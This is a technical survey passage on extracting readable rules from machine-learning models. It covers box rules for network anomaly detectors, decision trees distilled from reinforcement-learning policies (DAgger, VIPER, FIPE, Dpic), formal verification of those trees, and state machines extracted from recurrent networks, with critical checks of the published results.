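Suppose the detector accepts (1, 1), (2, 2), (6, 6) and (7, 7) but flags (2, 6). A single box would include the flagged example, so the algorithm forms two groups, which give two rules:

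- IF 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 AND 1 ≤ y ≤ 2 THEN normal
- IF 6 ≤ x ≤ 7 AND 6 ≤ y ≤ 7 THEN normal

Barbado and colleagues compared three ways of forming the smaller groups. The original method sets aside the examples in clean boxes and starts again with the rest. Their "keep" variant regroups all the examples each time, adding one more group. Their "split" variant divides only the faulty groups, each into two. If some features are categories, such as the make of a car, the algorithm draws separate boxes for every combination of categories in the data.

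They argue that fidelity needs no measurement here, because a clean box contains no example that the detector flags. But this is guaranteed only for the examples used to draw the boxes, and the argument does not account for accepted examples that no rule covers. The two rules above would treat (4, 4) as an anomaly, whether or not the detector accepts it.

Two of their other measures fill these gaps. Coverage is the share of accepted examples that fall inside a clean box. Stability is how often the rules and the detector agree on artificial examples close to typical ones, which amounts to fidelity on new inputs. They also measure the number and length of the rules and how much the boxes overlap.

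The tests used two data sets on seismic activity and one each on heart disease, calls to a call centre, vehicles and the US census. Each had between 669 and 106,819 examples. The RBF kernel needed significantly more rules for normal examples than a linear kernel did for "keep" and "split". Barbado and colleagues had expected it to need fewer, because its boundary wraps around the normal examples.

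"Split" covered more examples with clean rules than any other method, including a decision tree fitted to the detector's answers, but it often needed more rules. These rules can also be very long. The vehicle data have 49 numerical features, so a full box needs 98 limits, plus a value for each of 12 categories. "Keep" did best on a score that combines all the measures, but the ranking depends on how the measures are weighted, and Barbado and colleagues call their own formula naive.

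### Dividing the data by score and searching outwards

The boxes get smaller only where the detector has flagged training examples. With ν = 0.1 there are usually plenty, but a detector that accepts nearly all its training data flags hardly any. *Interpreting Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Security via Rule Extraction* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids depending on flagged examples by using the detector's scores and querying it about inputs outside the training data.

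Their method first divides the normal examples with a threshold tree, because one box around varied data would include a lot of empty space. For example, a server may handle web pages, email and databases, whose traffic looks quite different. The tree chooses its cuts much as an ordinary decision tree does, but uses the average normality score p in place of the share of a class. It makes the cut that most reduces the impurity 2p(1 − p).

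For example, four inputs with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 have an average score of 0.7 and an impurity of 0.42. A cut between the high and low scores gives two groups with impurities of 0.18 and 0.5, which average 0.34. A cut that puts one high and one low score on each side leaves the impurity at 0.42, so the tree uses the first cut.

Li and colleagues justify this by arguing that inputs of the same kind have similar scores. But the tree relies on the converse, that inputs with similar scores are of the same kind, which does not follow. If web and database traffic both score 0.9, separating them does not lower the impurity, so they can end up in the same box.

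In each leaf, the algorithm draws the smallest box around the examples that the detector accepts. It then looks for the detector's boundary, one feature at a time:

1. Choose random points on a side of the box, and further points just outside it.
2. Ask the detector for their scores and keep the least normal ones.
3. Estimate from pairs of points in which direction the score falls, and take a step that way.
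4. Repeat until the detector flags a point, and use that point's value as the new limit.

If the largest value in the leaf is 2.8 and the detector accepts 2.9 but flags 3.1, the limit moves from 2.8 to 3.1. If the score hardly changes along a feature, the search adds no limit for that feature.

Li and colleagues tested the method on three collections of network traffic, in which each example summarises one connection by features such as its duration and average packet size. They trained four detectors on normal traffic: an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder (which adds randomness to the hidden representation), a one-class support vector machine and an isolation forest, which flags inputs that a few random cuts separate from the rest. Fidelity on one of the collections, CIC-IDS2017, was as follows:

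| Extraction method | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | One-class machine | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbado and colleagues | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Knowledge distillation | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Trustee | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| EGDT | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Knowledge distillation, Trustee and EGDT fit decision trees to the detector's output, and LIME combines explanations of single inputs. These methods were designed for models with labelled classes but received only normal examples, so the comparison shows only that they are unsuited to this task. Li and colleagues also wrote their own version of Barbado and colleagues' method, which needs flagged examples.

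They then tested what each part of their method contributes. Removing the tree lowered fidelity by only 1.2 percentage points on CIC-IDS2017 and 0.6 on another dataset, TON-IoT. Removing the outward search lowered fidelity by 2 points on CIC-IDS2017, but from 0.984 to 0.065 on TON-IoT.

That last figure does not fit the published formula. The formula accepts an input if it lies in the original box or within the new limits, so the search can only make the rules accept more inputs. Attacks make up about three quarters of TON-IoT, so rules that disagree with an accurate detector on 94% of inputs must be accepting most of the attacks. Accepting more inputs could not correct that. Either the figure is wrong or the program does something that the formula leaves out.

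The method's fidelity stayed above 0.99 when hidden attacks made up as much as 10% of the training data. With 10% random noise, however, its fidelity to the isolation forest dropped to 0.51.

### Rules on a network switch

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Genos*, put such rules on a programmable network switch, which can check traffic as it passes. Large detectors are too slow for this, but a switch can compare numbers with limits very quickly. The switch cannot divide, so it compares totals instead of averages. For example, to test whether the average size of eight packets exceeds 101.68, it checks whether their total exceeds 813.44.

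Genos uses the same kind of tree and outward search. It needed 17 to 29 rules for each of the four detectors, which is few enough to read, although a box for the 30 features can still contain up to 60 limits. The prototype kept up with traffic of 100 gigabits per second.

*Genos* compares the method's fidelity on CIC-IDS2017 and TON-IoT with that of EGDT, Trustee and Mousika, a distillation method for switches. Genos had the highest fidelity for every detector on both data sets, with some values above 0.999 and an average of 97.79%. But the eight corresponding values from 2023 have the same average, and the lowest robustness score is also the same in both years. The 2024 figures therefore appear to repeat the earlier results, even though *Genos* describes a different split between training and test data.

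A new feature of Genos lets operators correct false alarms without retraining the detector. If the rules reject an input because a box is too narrow, Genos adds another box in the same leaf. If the detector rejects a whole leaf by mistake, Genos makes an exception for the part that contains the false alarms. The exception makes the rules more accurate but less faithful to the detector, since they accept inputs that it flags.

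### Fidelity when one outcome is rare

Suppose a detector flags 100 of 10,000 inputs, or 1%. The rule "everything is normal" agrees with it on the other 9,900, so its fidelity is 99%, although it catches no anomalies. Now take a set of rules that catches 90 of the 100 anomalies but also flags 200 normal inputs. It agrees with the detector on 90 + 9,700 inputs, so its fidelity is 97.9%, lower than that of the first rule even though it is more useful.

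Two separate rates show the difference. The true positive rate is the share of anomalies that the rules flag, and the true negative rate is the share of normal inputs that they accept. The useless rule has a true positive rate of 0% and a true negative rate of 100%, while the useful rules have rates of 90% and 98%.

This happened in a published test. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ano2Rule*, present an extended version of the 2023 method and add a fourth collection of traffic, CIC-IoT. These are *Ano2Rule*'s results for the autoencoder on that collection:

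| Extraction method | Fidelity | Attacks flagged | Normal inputs accepted | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbado and colleagues | 88.9% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Knowledge distillation | 88.1% | 0% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Trustee | 88.7% | 8.9% | 98.3% | 36.7% |
| EGDT | 89.8% | 9.4% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Ano2Rule | 92.7% | 81.7% | 92.8% | 99.9% |

For one detector, the five methods have similar fidelity, but only Ano2Rule flags more than a tenth of the attacks. For the variational autoencoder on the same collection, Trustee had higher fidelity than Ano2Rule (96.0% vs. 93.1%) but flagged fewer attacks (72% vs. 78%). *Ano2Rule* claims a fidelity above 0.95 on all the data sets, but its table includes values as low as 0.888. The paper is not an independent replication, because its figures for the other three data sets repeat those from 2023 and most of the researchers are the same.

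The opposite problem arises when anomalies are common. On CIC-IDS2017, Barbado and colleagues' rules accepted every input and had a fidelity of 0.0725 to the one-class machine. A rule that flagged every input would have scored 0.9275, exactly the fidelity reported for Li and colleagues' own method. The two methods' scores on TON-IoT, 0.0489 and 0.9511, also sum to 1. But Li and colleagues' reported true negative rates of 1.00 and 0.988 are inconsistent with flagging every input, so the tables probably contain an error.

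These rates also seem to use the true labels as their reference, which would mean they measure how well the rules catch attacks. The rules for the isolation forest on CIC-IDS2017 have a fidelity of 1.00, so both rates would be 1.00 if they measured agreement with the detector, but they are 0.997 and 0.984. Calculating the same rates against the detector's predictions would measure fidelity separately for each outcome.

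The robustness test makes small changes to the inputs that do not alter the detector's output, then checks whether the rules' output also stays the same. This matters in security because an attacker can easily vary a packet's size or timing. But rules that accept nearly every input can also be very robust, as the figures for knowledge distillation show. The score of 0% for Barbado and colleagues' method may come from features that were constant in the training data. A box has no width along such a feature, so any change to that feature moves an input outside the box.

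### What the rules reveal about a detector

Li and colleagues extracted a rule for normal traffic from a one-class machine and compared it with a denial-of-service attack, which tries to overwhelm a server. The rule required an average packet size above 101.68, an average gap between packets above 0.063 and a duration above 12.61. The attack's values were all below these thresholds, at 57.33, 0.00063 and 0.00126. The small packets and short gaps make sense because such attacks often send many small packets in quick succession. But Li and colleagues interpreted the rule themselves and acknowledge that security experts might see it differently.

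The rules can also show how an input would have to change to count as normal. *Ano2Rule* moves each out-of-range value inside the nearest limit of the box by 5% of the box's width. If a box runs from 10 to 20 and the value is 25, the new value is 19.5. The method tries this for every box and chooses the one that requires the fewest and smallest changes. On the two data sets with published figures, the detector classified at least 98% of the altered inputs as normal.

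A rule can also show that a detector has learned something about its training network that has little to do with attacks. *Genos* gives two examples of why its rules flagged an attacker's scan for open ports, the numbered entry points of a computer. One scan failed the condition "port above 1882" and the other failed "port at most 1883". Both also failed the conditions that a connection last longer than 13.082 and contain more than 116.48 packets.

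The shared limits suggest that all these conditions belong to one rule, which would accept only port 1883. *Genos* explains that normal traffic in the data came mainly from MQTT brokers, which pass messages between connected devices, and treats the port as a strong sign of scanning. But a short, harmless visit to a website would also break the rule, because web servers use other ports and the connection may need only a few dozen packets. An operator who read the rule before installing the detector on another network could foresee many false alarms.

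## Decision trees from policies: VIPER

A reinforcement learner learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. It tries actions in a game or simulator and gradually learns a policy, which maps each state (the situation it is in) to an action. The learner's return is the total reward it collects in an episode, such as one game. Trained policies are usually neural networks. The obvious way to get rules from one is to record the states it visits and the actions it takes, then fit a decision tree to the records.

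When a decision tree plays a game, its actions affect which states it sees next, so one mistake can take it into situations that the recorded data doesn't cover. Rules for an anomaly detector don't have this problem, because their errors don't affect which inputs arrive next.

### Why plain imitation drifts

Suppose a network has learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. It keeps the pole nearly upright, so records of its behavior contain hardly any steep angles. A tree fitted to these records pushes the wrong way once, and the pole leans further than it ever did for the network. The tree's own rules have now caused a distribution shift. The tree has no examples at such angles, so it is likely to make another mistake, which makes the pole lean even further.

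Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the tree chooses a different action from the network, averaged over the states the network visits. An episode lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

cost of the tree ≤ cost of the network + T²ε

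The square appears because mistakes occur at a rate of ε per step, and each can raise the cost of every remaining step. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost can be as high as 100, which is also the maximum cost of an episode. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for a tree that copies 99% of the network's actions.

The limit is pessimistic, but in some problems the cost does grow quadratically. Suppose the tree can never recover from a mistake, so the step where it makes one and every later step cost 1 each. The probability that the tree has made no mistake after t steps is 0.99ᵗ, so the expected cost over 100 steps is about 37. If the tree could recover from every mistake immediately, the expected cost would be 100 × 0.01 = 1.

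### Asking the network again

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It lets the learner make its mistakes during training and asks the expert what to do next. To extract a tree from a network, it works as follows:

1. Run the network, record its action in every state, and fit a tree.
2. Run the tree and note the states it reaches.
3. Ask the network which action it would choose in each of those states, and add the answers to the records.
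4. Fit a new tree to all the records and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the network can choose some of the actions so that a poor first tree does not fill the training data with irrelevant states. Ross and colleagues report that the version without this help often performs best.

DAgger is particularly convenient for rule extraction because the expert is a trained network, which can label thousands of states in seconds. In one test of DAgger, the expert was a person steering a car in a racing game, who had to label every new state by hand.

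Under certain conditions, DAgger reduces the extra cost to about uTε plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost is of order Tε. With u = 1 and the same ε and T as before, uTε is 1. If one mistake can lose the rest of the game, u can be as large as T, and the limit is 100 again.

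The two limits also use different error rates. In the second, ε is the error of the best single tree on all the states that the successive trees visited, which can be higher than that tree's error on the network's own states. The proof assumes a convex loss, which decision trees do not have, so DAgger is a sensible procedure for trees but has no guarantee.

Later theory has narrowed the gap between the two approaches. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the performance lost through plain imitation can also grow linearly with T. Their result for deterministic experts requires the learner to use the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving the expert's action a low probability, and to use one policy for all time steps. It also assumes that the expert's policy is one the learner can choose. That assumption rarely holds in rule extraction,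 because a tree small enough to read can seldom reproduce a network exactly. Such a tree will still make some mistakes on the network's own states, however many records one collects, and those mistakes can start the drift.

### What a mistake costs

DAgger treats every mistake equally, although a wrong move in Pong hardly matters while the ball is far away and loses the point when it is close. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction), which uses the network's Q-values to account for this difference. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the network's policy from then on. V(s) is the expected return if the network also chooses the action in s. The difference V(s) − Q(s, a) is therefore the expected return lost by taking action a once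 instead of the network's choice.

These prices add up to the whole loss. Imagine an episode that the network plays, and let the tree take over the first step, then the first two, and so on until it plays every step. Each change lowers the expected return by the price of the tree's action in the state it has reached. This gives

return of the network − return of the tree = expected sum of V(s) − Q(s, tree's action)

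where the sum runs over the states that the tree visits. If the tree's choices in a three-step episode have prices of 2, 0 and 5, the expected return is 7 lower.

A standard tree learner such as CART cannot use these prices directly, because it expects one correct action for each state and treats all the others as equally wrong. VIPER therefore assumes the worst and charges every wrong action the price of the worst one:

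w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions

If the network always chooses the action with the highest Q-value, w(s) is the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. The total weight of the tree's mistakes is an upper bound on the return it loses, so reducing that weight lowers the bound.

The rest of the algorithm is DAgger with an extra step. Before fitting each tree, VIPER resamples the records with probability proportional to w(s). CART then fits the tree to this sample, placing its splits mainly where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. For networks that output action probabilities instead of Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithms of the probabilities.

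### Three states, worked through

Suppose there is one feature, x, two actions, and 100 records of three states:

| State | x | Records | Q(left) | Q(right) | Network's action | w | Records × w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50 | 10 | 9 | left | 1 | 50 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | right | 10 | 100 |
| C | 3 | 40 | 10 | 9.5 | left | 0.5 | 20 |

A tree with a single split cannot get all three states right, because the network's action changes twice along x. Without weights, CART produces a tree that always goes left. It matches the network on 90 of the 100 records, but its ten mistakes in state B lose 10 each, or 100 in total.

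With the weights, state B makes up 100/170 = 59% of the new sample, and CART produces a different tree:

- IF x ≤ 1.5 THEN left
- IF x > 1.5 THEN right

This tree is wrong in state C, which accounts for 40 records, but each mistake reduces the return by only 0.5. Agreement has fallen from 90% to 60%, and the lost return from 100 to 20. The new tree will also visit the states in different proportions, so VIPER runs it, collects more records and fits again.

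With only two actions, there is only one possible mistake in each state, so the weight equals the loss from making it. With three or more, the weight can be too large because it is based on the worst action. If the Q-values are 10, 9.9 and 0, the weight is 10, although choosing the second-best action reduces the expected return by only 0.1.

### How large the trees are

In the cart-pole task, the state is the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. The policy pushes the cart left or right and earns 1 for every step on which the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. VIPER found a tree with one split and two leaves that scored 200. In Bastani and colleagues' comparison, fitted Q-iteration, an older method that trains a tree policy directly from rewards, had reached only 104.3 after 200,000 episodes.

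For the Atari game Pong, they used a network that plays from the screen's pixels, but gave the tree a short list of numbers, such as the position and velocity of the ball and the paddle. A game has 21 rounds, and the network won all of them. The smallest trees that reached a given return had these sizes:

| Return | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
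| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

The weighting therefore cuts the size by a factor of between 4 and 27. The last point is expensive, since going from 20 to 21 takes six times as many nodes. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, and therefore 385 rules, which few people would read through. Bastani and colleagues' main aim was to get trees that a computer can check. (A simulated running robot with continuous actions needed a tree of 9,757 nodes, and its return was slightly below the network's.)

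### What a computer can prove about a tree

A proof covers every starting state in a region, while test games cover only the situations that happen to come up. Bastani and colleagues proved three kinds of properties.

The first was correctness, in a simplified version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. VIPER had extracted a tree with 31 nodes that averaged the maximum score of 250 steps over 50 games. The goal was to prove that the tree never misses the ball. This follows if any ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, because the argument can then be repeated for as long as the game lasts. The tree divides the possible states into regions, and within each region the next state is a linear function of the current one. The claim can therefore be written as a large combination of linear inequalities, and Z3, an automatic solver, searches for a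 starting state that violates it.

Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. Bastani and colleagues traced the fault to a region of the state space where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added a split at the top of the tree that selects a safer one. Making the paddle one unit longer also fixed the fault. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

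Extraction introduced this fault, which the original network did not have, and it did not show up in 50 perfect games. The proof is valuable to someone who will use the tree instead of the network, but it does not apply to the network. The network could have other faults, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way of knowing whether it does.

"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" also proves that the cart-pole tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten steps of an episode and with a linear approximation of the physics.

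Stability, the second property, requires the system to settle at its target. A policy can earn a perfect return while the pole keeps swinging, and neither the cart-pole tree nor its network was stable. Bastani and colleagues had to extract another tree from a different teacher, a classical controller designed to be stable. This tree also had three nodes, with a formula for the force in each leaf. To prove stability, they looked for an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and always falling. Using an approximation of the physics, they proved that the system settles from any start at which all four numbers are within 0.03 of zero.

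The third property was robustness, or how far the input can change before the action does. In the tree from the worked example, a state at x = 1 is 0.5 from the threshold, so any smaller change leaves the action unchanged. In a larger tree, the algorithm finds the nearest point in each leaf that has a different action and takes the smallest distance. This took just under 2.9 seconds per state for the Pong tree with 769 nodes, and 36 to 40 seconds for DAgger's larger tree. Reluplex, a program that verifies neural networks, was run on the same five states with a network trained for the comparison. It took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

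### Agreement and return

The worked example showed that one tree can lose less return than another even though it agrees with the network less often. The rules' fidelity is how often they choose the same action as the network, and their return corresponds to a classifier's accuracy.

Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which reward and agreement with the best policy rank two policies in opposite orders. The states form a row, and the best policy moves left and steps down just before the end, where it collects a reward of, say, 99. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy in every state but one, yet it misses the reward and gets nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees in almost every state but collects a reward of more than 98 at the other end.

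An earlier extraction method, presented in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), judged its trees by their agreement with the policy. Few recorded states reach each node deep in a tree, so the method models the distribution of the recorded states and draws new ones that satisfy all the conditions leading to a node. It then runs the policy on these new states and uses the resulting actions to choose the split.

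One of their tests was mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to get up a hill. Their tree agreed with the policy on 81.3% of test states, compared with 78.6% for an ordinary CART tree. That is a difference of about three states out of 100, although the figures are medians over 20 random splits of the data. Their tree still chose a different action from the policy in almost one state out of five, and the agreement figure does not measure whether these differences would keep the car from reaching the top.

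Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report both measures. On mountain car, where each step gives a reward of −1, their network had an average return of −154. Agreement rose steadily with tree depth, and trees with seven or more levels matched or slightly exceeded the network's return. On cart-pole, agreement was about the same at every depth, and three splits were enough for a perfect return.

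Dahlin and colleagues measured agreement on an evenly spaced grid of states. A cart-pole episode starts with the cart within 0.05 of the centre, but the grid extends to 2.4 on either side. They point out that the grid probably includes many states that a good policy rarely meets, and that this may explain why agreement and return were not clearly related for some of their trees. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which states it covers. The states that the network visits are the natural choice for describing its usual behaviour, while those that the tree visits show where the two would choose different actions if the tree were in control.

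A tree can match the network's return and still base its actions on different conditions. In cart-pole, any policy that keeps the pole up scores 200, whether it makes many small corrections or a few late ones. The three-node tree shows that a single condition is enough to balance the pole, but the network receives four numbers and may well use all of them.

High agreement does not settle the question either, because the tree may use a different rule from the network. Suppose a network playing Pong follows the ball, so its paddle is usually already moving in the right direction. A tree that receives the paddle's velocity could agree with the network on most steps by keeping the paddle moving the same way, without using any information about the ball. To detect this, one would have to change the ball's position without changing the paddle's velocity and check whether the tree and the network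 still choose the same action. Records of normal play contain few such combinations of position and velocity.

### Rewarding agreement

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that VIPER optimises the wrong objective for explanation. It gives little weight to states where the Q-values are close together, so the tree can choose a different action from the network in those states with little penalty. A person who uses the tree to explain the network's action in such a state may be reading a rule for a different action.

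Their method, fidelity-induced policy extraction (FIPE), subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the return:

U − η · (p − q)²

U is the return from the current step onward, p is the network's probability for an action, q is the tree's probability for the same action, and η sets the weight given to agreement. If the network chooses an action with probability 0.9 and the tree chooses it with probability 0.2, the penalty is 0.49η.

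A decision tree cannot follow this formula step by step, so FIPE uses the formula to choose between whole trees. In each round, it builds one tree from the old records and another from the old and new records combined, then keeps the one with the higher penalised return. It stores up to ten trees, ranks them in short test games and drops the worst.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a trained network as the teacher. One task had three marines on each side and another had eight. They also tried FIPE with two models that are not rules, nearest neighbours and a support vector machine:

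| Method | Three marines: wins | Three marines: agreement | Eight marines: wins | Eight marines: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger tree | 77.2% | 71.7% | 22.8% | 76.7% |
| VIPER tree | 77.8% | 66.0% | 0.7% | 76.5% |
| FIPE tree | 87.7% | 89.3% | 24.0% | 79.1% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 94.4% | 92.3% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 86.2% | 90.3% | 78.8% | 76.9% |

With three marines, FIPE raised the tree's agreement by 23 percentage points over VIPER, and the tree also won more often. The penalty may not explain all of the improvement, because FIPE also selects its trees differently.

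With eight marines, FIPE hardly improved on DAgger, and Liu and colleagues concede that none of the trees captured the complex behaviour. They blame the large number of inputs. VIPER almost never won, which they say is because it discards too many useful records when Q-values are similar.

The results for eight marines are also the clearest evidence that models with similar agreement can have very different returns. All five models agreed with the network on between 76.5% and 79.1% of actions, yet they won from 0.7% to 78.8% of their battles. The tree with the highest agreement lost three battles out of four. A few decisions can determine the outcome of a battle, but they have little effect on agreement averaged over all steps.

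### When several actions are equally good

Some disagreements between the tree and the network are harmless. In Pong, while the ball is moving away, the paddle can often go up, go down or stay still without affecting the result. The network's action then depends on tiny differences between its Q-values. A tree needs extra splits to reproduce these actions, and those splits don't help a reader understand how the network plays. A measure of literal agreement still counts each mismatch as an error.

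VIPER solves only part of this problem. If all the actions are equally good, the weight is zero and the record drops out. But if two actions are equally good and a third would lose the game, the weight is high, and VIPER treats the second good action as a serious mistake.

Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, let a state have several correct actions. They count an action as correct if the network gives it at least 90% of the probability of the most likely action. If the network gives "jump" 0.46, "right" 0.43 and "stay" 0.11, the cut-off is 0.414, so both "jump" and "right" are correct. The approach relies on the training method giving nearly equal probabilities to actions of similar quality, and not all reinforcement-learning methods do this.

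The rules come from CN2, which learns one rule at a time and removes the examples it covers before looking for the next. It normally scores a rule by its coverage multiplied by its gain in accuracy over the whole data set. An example with two correct actions confuses the usual formula, which can count it as both a success and a failure. Coppens and colleagues count each example once, as a success if the rule's action is among its correct ones:

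score = (Ê / E) · (P̂ / Ê − P / E)

E is the number of examples, and P is the number for which the action is correct. The hats mark the same counts among the examples the rule covers. If "jump" is correct in 60 of 100 states, and a rule for "jump" covers 20 states and is right in 18 of them, the score is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.06.

On artificial data with two labels, where some points could have either, the standard score produced seven rules and the new score produced three. The three rules amount to a single cut at x = 1 plus a default. The extra rules only described which of the two acceptable labels a point happened to get.

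The main test was a level of a Mario game in which the player collects red coins and avoids green and blue ones. The network's input is the 10 by 10 grid of squares around Mario, and its output is one of six actions. The method extracted ten rules from 50 recorded episodes. One rule moves Mario right if there is a brick in one particular square and a red coin in another.

These ten rules are readable, but an agent that follows them plays badly. Seven of them end in "jump", which is usually the best single action, but Mario also has to move right to finish the level. Accepting only the network's top action made the list longer but did not improve play, so tied actions did not cause the failure.

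A second phase repairs the rules. It runs the network for an episode and notes every state in which the rule that fires would choose a different action from the network. For each faulty rule, it gathers these states and some that the rule got right, then searches for more specific rules that begin with the faulty rule's conditions. It puts the new rules in front of the old one as exceptions. For instance, the fourth rule is to jump if two particular squares are empty. One of its exceptions adds five conditions, and its action is to go right.

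Over 50 episodes, the refined list earned about the same return as the network. Coppens and colleagues write that the ten original rules still provide a high-level view, with the exceptions filling in the detail. That description is generous, because the ten rules cannot finish the level. They say that refinement adds many rules but do not give the length of the refined list, so it is hard to tell how readable it is. The second phase also collects its corrections while the network is playing, so it lacks the protection against drift that DAgger provides, although this did not seem to matter on a single level.

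### A price for every action

*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) handles ties and near-ties by replacing VIPER's single weight with a separate penalty for each action, V(s) − Q(s, a). Its method, Dpic, changes the tree learner to use these penalties. Each leaf takes the action with the lowest total penalty over its records.

Take two states with these Q-values:

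| State | Up | Stay | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 9.9 | 10 |

VIPER labels the first state "up" and the second "down", each with a weight of 10, so it needs a split to separate them. Dpic compares the total loss of each action across the two states, which is 0.2 for "stay" and 10 each for "up" and "down". It can therefore put both states in one leaf and choose "stay", even though the network chooses "stay" in neither state.

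However, the total loss is a poor guide for choosing splits. If the same action has the lowest loss on both sides of every possible split, no split reduces the total, so it can't be used to distinguish useful splits from useless ones. Li and colleagues therefore choose splits by the entropy of the loss distribution over actions, much as ordinary decision-tree learners use the entropy of labels.

Dpic uses only records of the network's own play. Li and colleagues argue that DAgger's extra records can distort a tree, because some come from states that the network would never reach. But the losses assigned to individual disagreements add up to the true loss only over the states that the tree visits. The network's states are a good approximation only if the tree stays close to them, which a small tree may fail to do. A second version of Dpic therefore adds a fixed penalty, α, for every disagreement.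 On cart-pole with a limit of three nodes, Dpic scored 17.8 without the penalty and 175.7 with it, the same as plain imitation. With 31 nodes, Dpic without the penalty scored 199.2, the best result in the comparison.

Li and colleagues tested six tree sizes on each of cart-pole, mountain car and acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum). They report that Dpic had the highest return in 15 of the 18 settings, counting the best of its four versions in each. No single version beat all the competing methods in more than 11 settings. On acrobot, most of the trees scored higher than the network that taught them. The network's return was −102.0, and even the smallest tree from plain imitation scored −84.3. Trees that do so much better than the network presumably choose different actions in some states, so their high returns don't show that they imitate it faithfully.

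On Pong, they also compared the states that the tree and the network visit, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions are the same. The distance was 0.0871 for Dpic and 0.3445 for VIPER, with comparable returns, so Dpic's tree played more like the network. VIPER without the DAgger loop stayed about as close to the network as Dpic did, but its return was −7.6 instead of 21.0, so a tree can evidently visit much the same states as the network and still score much worse.

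Their last tests included a commercial fighting game, in which the network had an average return of 194. Plain imitation produced a tree with a return of 188, and the two versions of Dpic reached 191 and 195. These differences are small compared with the variation between games. However, Li and colleagues found that the trees differed in which features mattered most for the attacks. The plain imitation tree relied mainly on basic information such as the distance to the opponent, and the Dpic tree on how far the player had got in a combination of blows. They consider the Dpic tree more reasonable, since combinations are the best way to win. But it may rely on combinations because Dpic gives more weight to whatever affects the return, and not because the network uses them. The two trees play almost equally well but explain the network differently, and finding out which explanation is right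 would require testing the network itself.

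## State machines from policies with memory

VIPER's trees choose an action from the current input alone, which is enough if the network does the same. Many policies, however, are recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state (a list of numbers) from one step to the next. At each step, a recurrent network combines the old hidden state h with features f of the new observation, such as a screen image, and chooses its action from the result:

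new h = δ(old h, f), action = π(new h)

Suppose a robot drives along corridors and turns right at every junction, unless it has passed a red sign since its last turn, in which case it turns left. Its camera shows the same picture at the junction either way, so a decision tree that uses only the current picture gives the same turn in both cases. If half the junctions follow a red sign, the tree is wrong at half of them. Giving the tree the last ten pictures works only if the sign is never more than ten steps back.

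### Moore machines

A Moore machine can describe this policy. It has a finite number of states, one of which is the starting state, and a finite number of possible observations. Each state has one action, and a table gives the next state for every combination of state and observation. The robot needs four states:

| State | Action | Next, after plain corridor | Next, after red sign | Next, after junction |
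|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | forward | A | B | C |
| B | forward | B | B | D |
| C | turn right | A | B | C |
| D | turn left | A | B | C |

Each entry is a rule, such as "IF the state is B AND the robot sees a junction THEN go to state D and turn left". States A and B have the same action, but they lead to different turns at the next junction because they hold different memories of the sign.

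### Clustering hidden states

In the 1990s, researchers extracted state machines from recurrent networks trained on labelled examples to recognise strings of symbols. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, clustered the values of the hidden units and treated each cluster as a state. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the general method, which is to record the hidden state after every symbol, cluster these hidden states, note which cluster follows which after each symbol, and merge states that behave alike.

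This can go wrong if the clustering merges two different states. In the robot example, the hidden states for A and B might be similar because both lead to "forward". If k-means puts them in one cluster, a junction sometimes leads from that cluster to C and sometimes to D, so the machine looks random although the network is not. Wang and colleagues keep only the most frequent transition for each symbol, which removes the conflict but makes the machine wrong in the less frequent case.

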